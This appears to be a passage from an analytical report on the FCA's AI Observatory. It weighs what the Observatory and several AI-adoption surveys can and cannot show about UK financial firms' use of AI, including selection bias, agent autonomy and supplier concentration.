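Checking a supplier is hard even for larger firms. The FCA has called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether a supplier's AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*. Part of the difficulty, according to members of the AI Consortium, a group convened by the Bank of England and the FCA, is that suppliers reveal little about their models and that a system may contain several models that change independently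 (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

The contract can deal with some of this. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* recommends a minimum notice period before the supplier changes a model, a separate environment where the customer can test the new version, and a right to delay the change if the risk is unacceptable. It also suggests that financial firms may want service levels for accuracy and bias. For this lender, the supplier could commit to a maximum rate of false alarms. A small customer may not be able to negotiate all these terms, but it would learn something useful from a refusal.

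The lender then has to make someone accountable for the tool. Mondaq expects the FCA to want firms to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. The head of the fraud team might review the false alarms each week, while the senior manager responsible for lending decides whether the tool may reject applications automatically. The lender should decide in advance what would make it switch the tool off, such as a sudden doubling of the alerts.

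Finally, the lender needs a plan in case it loses the tool, because the supplier could fail, raise its price or withdraw the model. The contract should let the lender retrieve its data and past scores in a usable form. Staff should rehearse a fallback, perhaps simple rules with manual review of the largest loans. If the fallback is a second product from the Observatory, the lender should ask which underlying AI model each supplier uses, since two fraud tools built on the same model could fail at the same time.

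## How far the Observatory shows the real state of AI adoption

At the launch, the FCA promised a "comprehensive view" of how financial services are adopting AI. The Observatory has examples in 150 areas of activity, so it may well cover a wide range of uses, but it cannot show how common each use is because organisations choose whether to appear in it.

The FCA was more careful in describing its other source on adoption, its joint survey with the Bank of England. The two regulators published the latest results on 26 October 2026, 24 days before the Observatory opened. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), they presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment. The survey had 196 respondents, including some that did not use AI. The Observatory covers roughly as many organisations but leaves out non-users,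 so it seems no more comprehensive than the survey.

### Volunteers and samples

To measure adoption, researchers define a population, such as all UK businesses, then choose a sample that reflects its make-up and ask each business the same questions. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws mainly on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026).

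That result depends as much on the 68% of businesses that did not use AI as on the 32% that did. The Observatory does not include non-users, since a firm without AI has nothing to submit. It also would not change if every bank outside the catalogue stopped using AI.

Even among organisations that use AI, those that come forward probably differ from those that don't (*selection bias*). Software suppliers want customers, so they have a strong reason to take part. A small insurer that uses an ordinary chatbot may not think it worth describing, or may have nobody with time to fill in the form. A bank with an unusually good trading model has a commercial reason to keep it secret, and a bank with a good fraud-detection model does not want to help criminals evade it. Some of the industry's most important systems are therefore among the least likely to appear in the catalogue.

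Failed projects are likely to be missing too, which can lead to *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose 100 insurers each try an AI system for handling claims. After two years, 30 have it in full production, 20 are still running a pilot and 50 have given up. If 40% of the first group, 20% of the second and 2% of the third submit an entry, the catalogue will contain 12 production systems, four pilots and one abandoned project. In the catalogue, 12 of 17 projects, or 71%, would have reached production, when the true figure is 30%.

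More entries would not correct this. If ten times as many insurers behaved the same way, the visitor would see 120 successes out of 170 and be more confident in the wrong answer.

CFTE told potential contributors that the industry lacked a clear view of what was happening with AI in practice. That view should include disappointments, and the FCA's good practice report is a better source for those than the Observatory. The report draws partly on supervisory work, in which firms have less control over what the regulator sees. According to National Law Review, the FCA found, for example, that some firms assumed their AI's output was clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood it.

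### The joint survey of October 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the FCA, after those in 2019, 2022 and 2024. Participation was voluntary and open to all firms until 31 July 2026, according to Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. The survey therefore has its own selection bias. A firm with an AI team has someone to answer the questions, while a three-person mortgage broker that uses no AI may see no point in responding.

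Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI. The share among all UK financial firms is probably lower, for the reason just given. But the survey recorded about 27 firms that did not use AI, and it asked how important firms' AI systems were and what was holding adoption back.

The 2024 figure was 75%, and the Bank and the FCA warned against a direct comparison because both the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. The mix of respondents alone could change the figure. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had 118 respondents, including 19 insurers and 18 international banks. About 95% of those 37 firms used AI, so about 66% of the other 81 did. At the same rates of use, the overall figure for 2024 would have been about 80% if insurers and international banks had made up half the respondents instead of just under a third.

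That would account for five of the 11 percentage points between the two surveys. The mix could instead have shifted towards small firms that use less AI, in which case the real growth was faster than it looks.

The figures on types of AI are even harder to compare. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) compares generative AI's 56% share of reported systems in 2026 with a 17% share for foundation models in 2024. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, so the two categories overlap but are not identical. The 2024 figure is also a share of use cases rather than systems, and one use case can cover several systems. Generative AI has surely grown a great deal, but these two figures are not enough to conclude that it has more than tripled.

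### Agents and outside suppliers

Only 105 of the 196 respondents completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% (84 firms) had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Lewis Silkin gives the 80% as a share of survey respondents without mentioning the smaller base. If none of the other 91 firms had deployed agents, the share across all 196 would be 43%. The true share is probably between 43% and 80%, because firms willing to answer detailed questions about AI are likely to use more of it.

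"Deployed" also covers systems with very different levels of autonomy. Most firms with agents used them to support decisions that people made and carried out. Among full respondents, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within set rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

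Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning those with the greatest impact on the business. Firms also knew less about suppliers' systems than about their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for suppliers' systems. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contract terms.

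When the regulators asked what limited the use of outside suppliers' AI, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience, and 34% named a lack of transparency, according to DIGIT. Firms considered UK data protection and privacy law the heaviest regulatory burden, followed by international rules such as the EU's AI Act. These obstacles barely appear in a catalogue. If a lender rejects a fraud tool because the supplier won't explain how it works, the supplier may still have an entry, but the catalogue won't record the lender's decision.

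AI use is also heavily concentrated in a few firms. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones. The Observatory could therefore include hundreds of organisations and still miss much of the most important AI if a few big banks stayed out or listed only one or two systems each.

### Why surveys disagree about adoption

For its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the University of Cambridge, ran an international survey of financial firms, the companies that sell them AI, and regulators. Its partners on the report included the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached an advanced stage, about twice the share of regulators that had done so. Young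 financial technology companies were ahead of established firms.

That is close to the joint survey's result, but other surveys have produced very different figures. A government survey in early 2025 found that 21% of UK firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, according to the UK Government's adoption plan. The software supplier Finastra found that 99% of UK financial firms used it, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*.

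| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government survey, early 2025 | UK firms in finance and real estate | 21% |
| Joint survey, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | 75% |
| Cambridge survey, 2026 | Financial firms worldwide | 81%, at some level |
| Joint survey, 2026 | 196 UK financial firms | 86% |
| Finastra survey, 2026 | Senior executives at large financial firms | 99% of UK firms |

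Firm size explains much of the gap between the Finastra and government figures. Across the UK economy, large firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. Finastra surveyed only executives at large firms, while the government's category includes small firms and groups estate agents with banks. Timing also matters because AI use across the economy doubled in the year after the government's first survey. Finastra sells technology to banks, so it has an interest in reporting that the debate about adopting AI is over.

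All five figures could be correct for the firms they describe. The Observatory is not in the table because nobody can calculate a share of firms from it.

The Cambridge survey also suggests that a catalogue with many suppliers might underplay security, even if they describe their own products sincerely. Adversarial AI threats, such as attacks that use AI, were a priority for 35% of AI vendors, compared with 50% of financial firms and 57% of regulators, according to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*. The gap was similar for cyber and operational resilience, which 32% of vendors, 46% of firms and 59% of regulators considered a priority.

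### Do the highlighted themes match what firms do?

The FCA highlighted financial crime, compliance, agentic payments and neurosymbolic AI at the launch. The emphasis on financial crime matches how firms use AI. In the 2024 joint survey, 33% of firms used AI to detect fraud, and only optimising internal processes (41%) and cybersecurity (37%) were more common uses. In Finastra's survey, 71% of firms were running or piloting AI for risk management and fraud detection, which tied with data analysis as the most common use.

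Compliance looks like an area of growth. In 2024, a further 32% of firms expected to start using AI for regulatory compliance and reporting within three years. Only customer support had a larger expected increase, at 36%.

Agentic payments are rare. In 2026, at most nine firms (9% of full respondents) used agents to initiate payments or planned to within a year. Neurosymbolic AI appears to be rarer still. The Bank of England reported in 2024 that gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees, was the most common type of model, at 32% of use cases. Transformers, the design behind language models, came next at 10%. The Bank did not include neurosymbolic systems among the other notable types.

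Much of what firms do with AI is more routine. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of reported systems in 2026, more than any other area. The most widely deployed agents helped staff with office work and coding, while 16% of full respondents used agents for automated messages to customers. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), software engineering was the most mature use of AI in finance worldwide, and AI had so far made firms more efficient without transforming their business models.

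The Observatory may contain many coding assistants and document tools, since CFTE asked for examples of automated operations. Announcements naturally highlight new uses, and a bank gains little from learning that other banks use AI to write code. But anyone who read the four highlights as a summary of adoption would think payment agents were a major use of AI, when at least 91% of full respondents neither had them nor planned to adopt them within a year.

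### What a count of entries can show

If each organisation has only one entry, there are about 1.3 entries per area, which gives visitors little to compare. Three entries each would make 600, or four per area, but would still cover only part of many organisations' AI use. In 2024 the median firm in the joint survey had nine use cases, and the median large UK bank had 39.

Small counts also vary a good deal by chance. If 600 entries fell at random into 150 equally popular areas, about eight areas would have eight or more entries, at least twice the average. A visitor who ranked the areas by number of entries could easily mistake those eight for the industry's most popular uses of AI.

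The same reasoning casts some doubt on the figure of 150. If only 200 entries fell at random across 150 areas, about 40 areas would be empty. The FCA says the use cases span all 150, so either there are many more than 200 entries or CFTE drew up the areas to fit the examples it had. In the second case, the figure would depend as much on how finely CFTE divided the examples as on how widely the industry uses AI.

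Changes over time need even more careful interpretation. Suppose the Observatory has four entries on agentic payments at launch and 12 a year later. If the catalogue has tripled from 600 entries to 1,800, agentic payments still make up 0.7% of it. If it has grown only to 900, their share has doubled to 1.3%. That increase is more notable, but it could still have happened because more firms had heard of the Observatory, or because suppliers had begun to describe existing products as agentic to meet demand for agents.

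The Observatory's team could get a more reliable answer by following the same organisations. Every November it could ask the original 200 which of their listed systems were still running, which they had closed, and what they had added. If 20 of them had added payment agents and three had closed one, the increase could not be explained by new organisations joining the catalogue. The answers would also show how many systems survive from year to year, so fewer failures would go unrecorded. The results would still describe only organisations that had volunteered.

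Entries are much better evidence that a use exists than of how common it is. One accurate entry shows that somebody has built a neurosymbolic tool for money-laundering checks, even though such tools may be too rare to appear in a survey of 196 firms. Entries also add detail to survey percentages. A reader who learns from the joint survey that 16% of firms use agents to communicate with customers could use the Observatory to see what some of those agents do.

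The FCA could easily link the Observatory to the next joint survey by asking firms in the survey whether they have systems in the Observatory. If 15% of firms that use AI said yes, and most of them were large banks, readers would know roughly how much the catalogue was missing and from which kinds of firm.

### What supervisors need to monitor

The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report considers what authorities should monitor to notice when AI threatens the financial system as a whole. They need to know how critical AI systems are to the firms that use them, how far firms depend on the same suppliers, and whether firms' models are so alike that they might make the same mistake at once.

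The Observatory can show little about how critical AI systems are to the firms that use them. In the joint survey, firms rate how material their systems are without being named in the results. In a public catalogue, a bank would have to disclose that it could not operate properly without a particular system, which would worry customers and interest attackers.

The Observatory could do more to show supplier concentration. In the joint survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest providers of access to AI models for 54%. According to Lewis Silkin, firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan.

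The Observatory names many of the companies whose products financial firms buy, but this may not show how many of those products depend on the same model or cloud provider. Forty fraud tools from 40 companies would look diverse even if 30 of them relied on the same language model. If each entry named the underlying model and cloud provider, anyone could count how many products shared them. Supervisors would still need the firms' own figures to know how much business depended on each model or provider.

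Correlated models are the hardest to detect from a catalogue. Two funds could sell at the same moment even if their trading models came from different suppliers, because both models might have learned from the same market data. Sharing a language model, on the other hand, can create little common risk for two banks if one uses it to summarise meetings and the other to answer customers. A cluster of similar trading tools in the Observatory would give supervisors a reason to look more closely, but they would have to get details of the models' data and past trades from the firms to run simulations like the Bank's.
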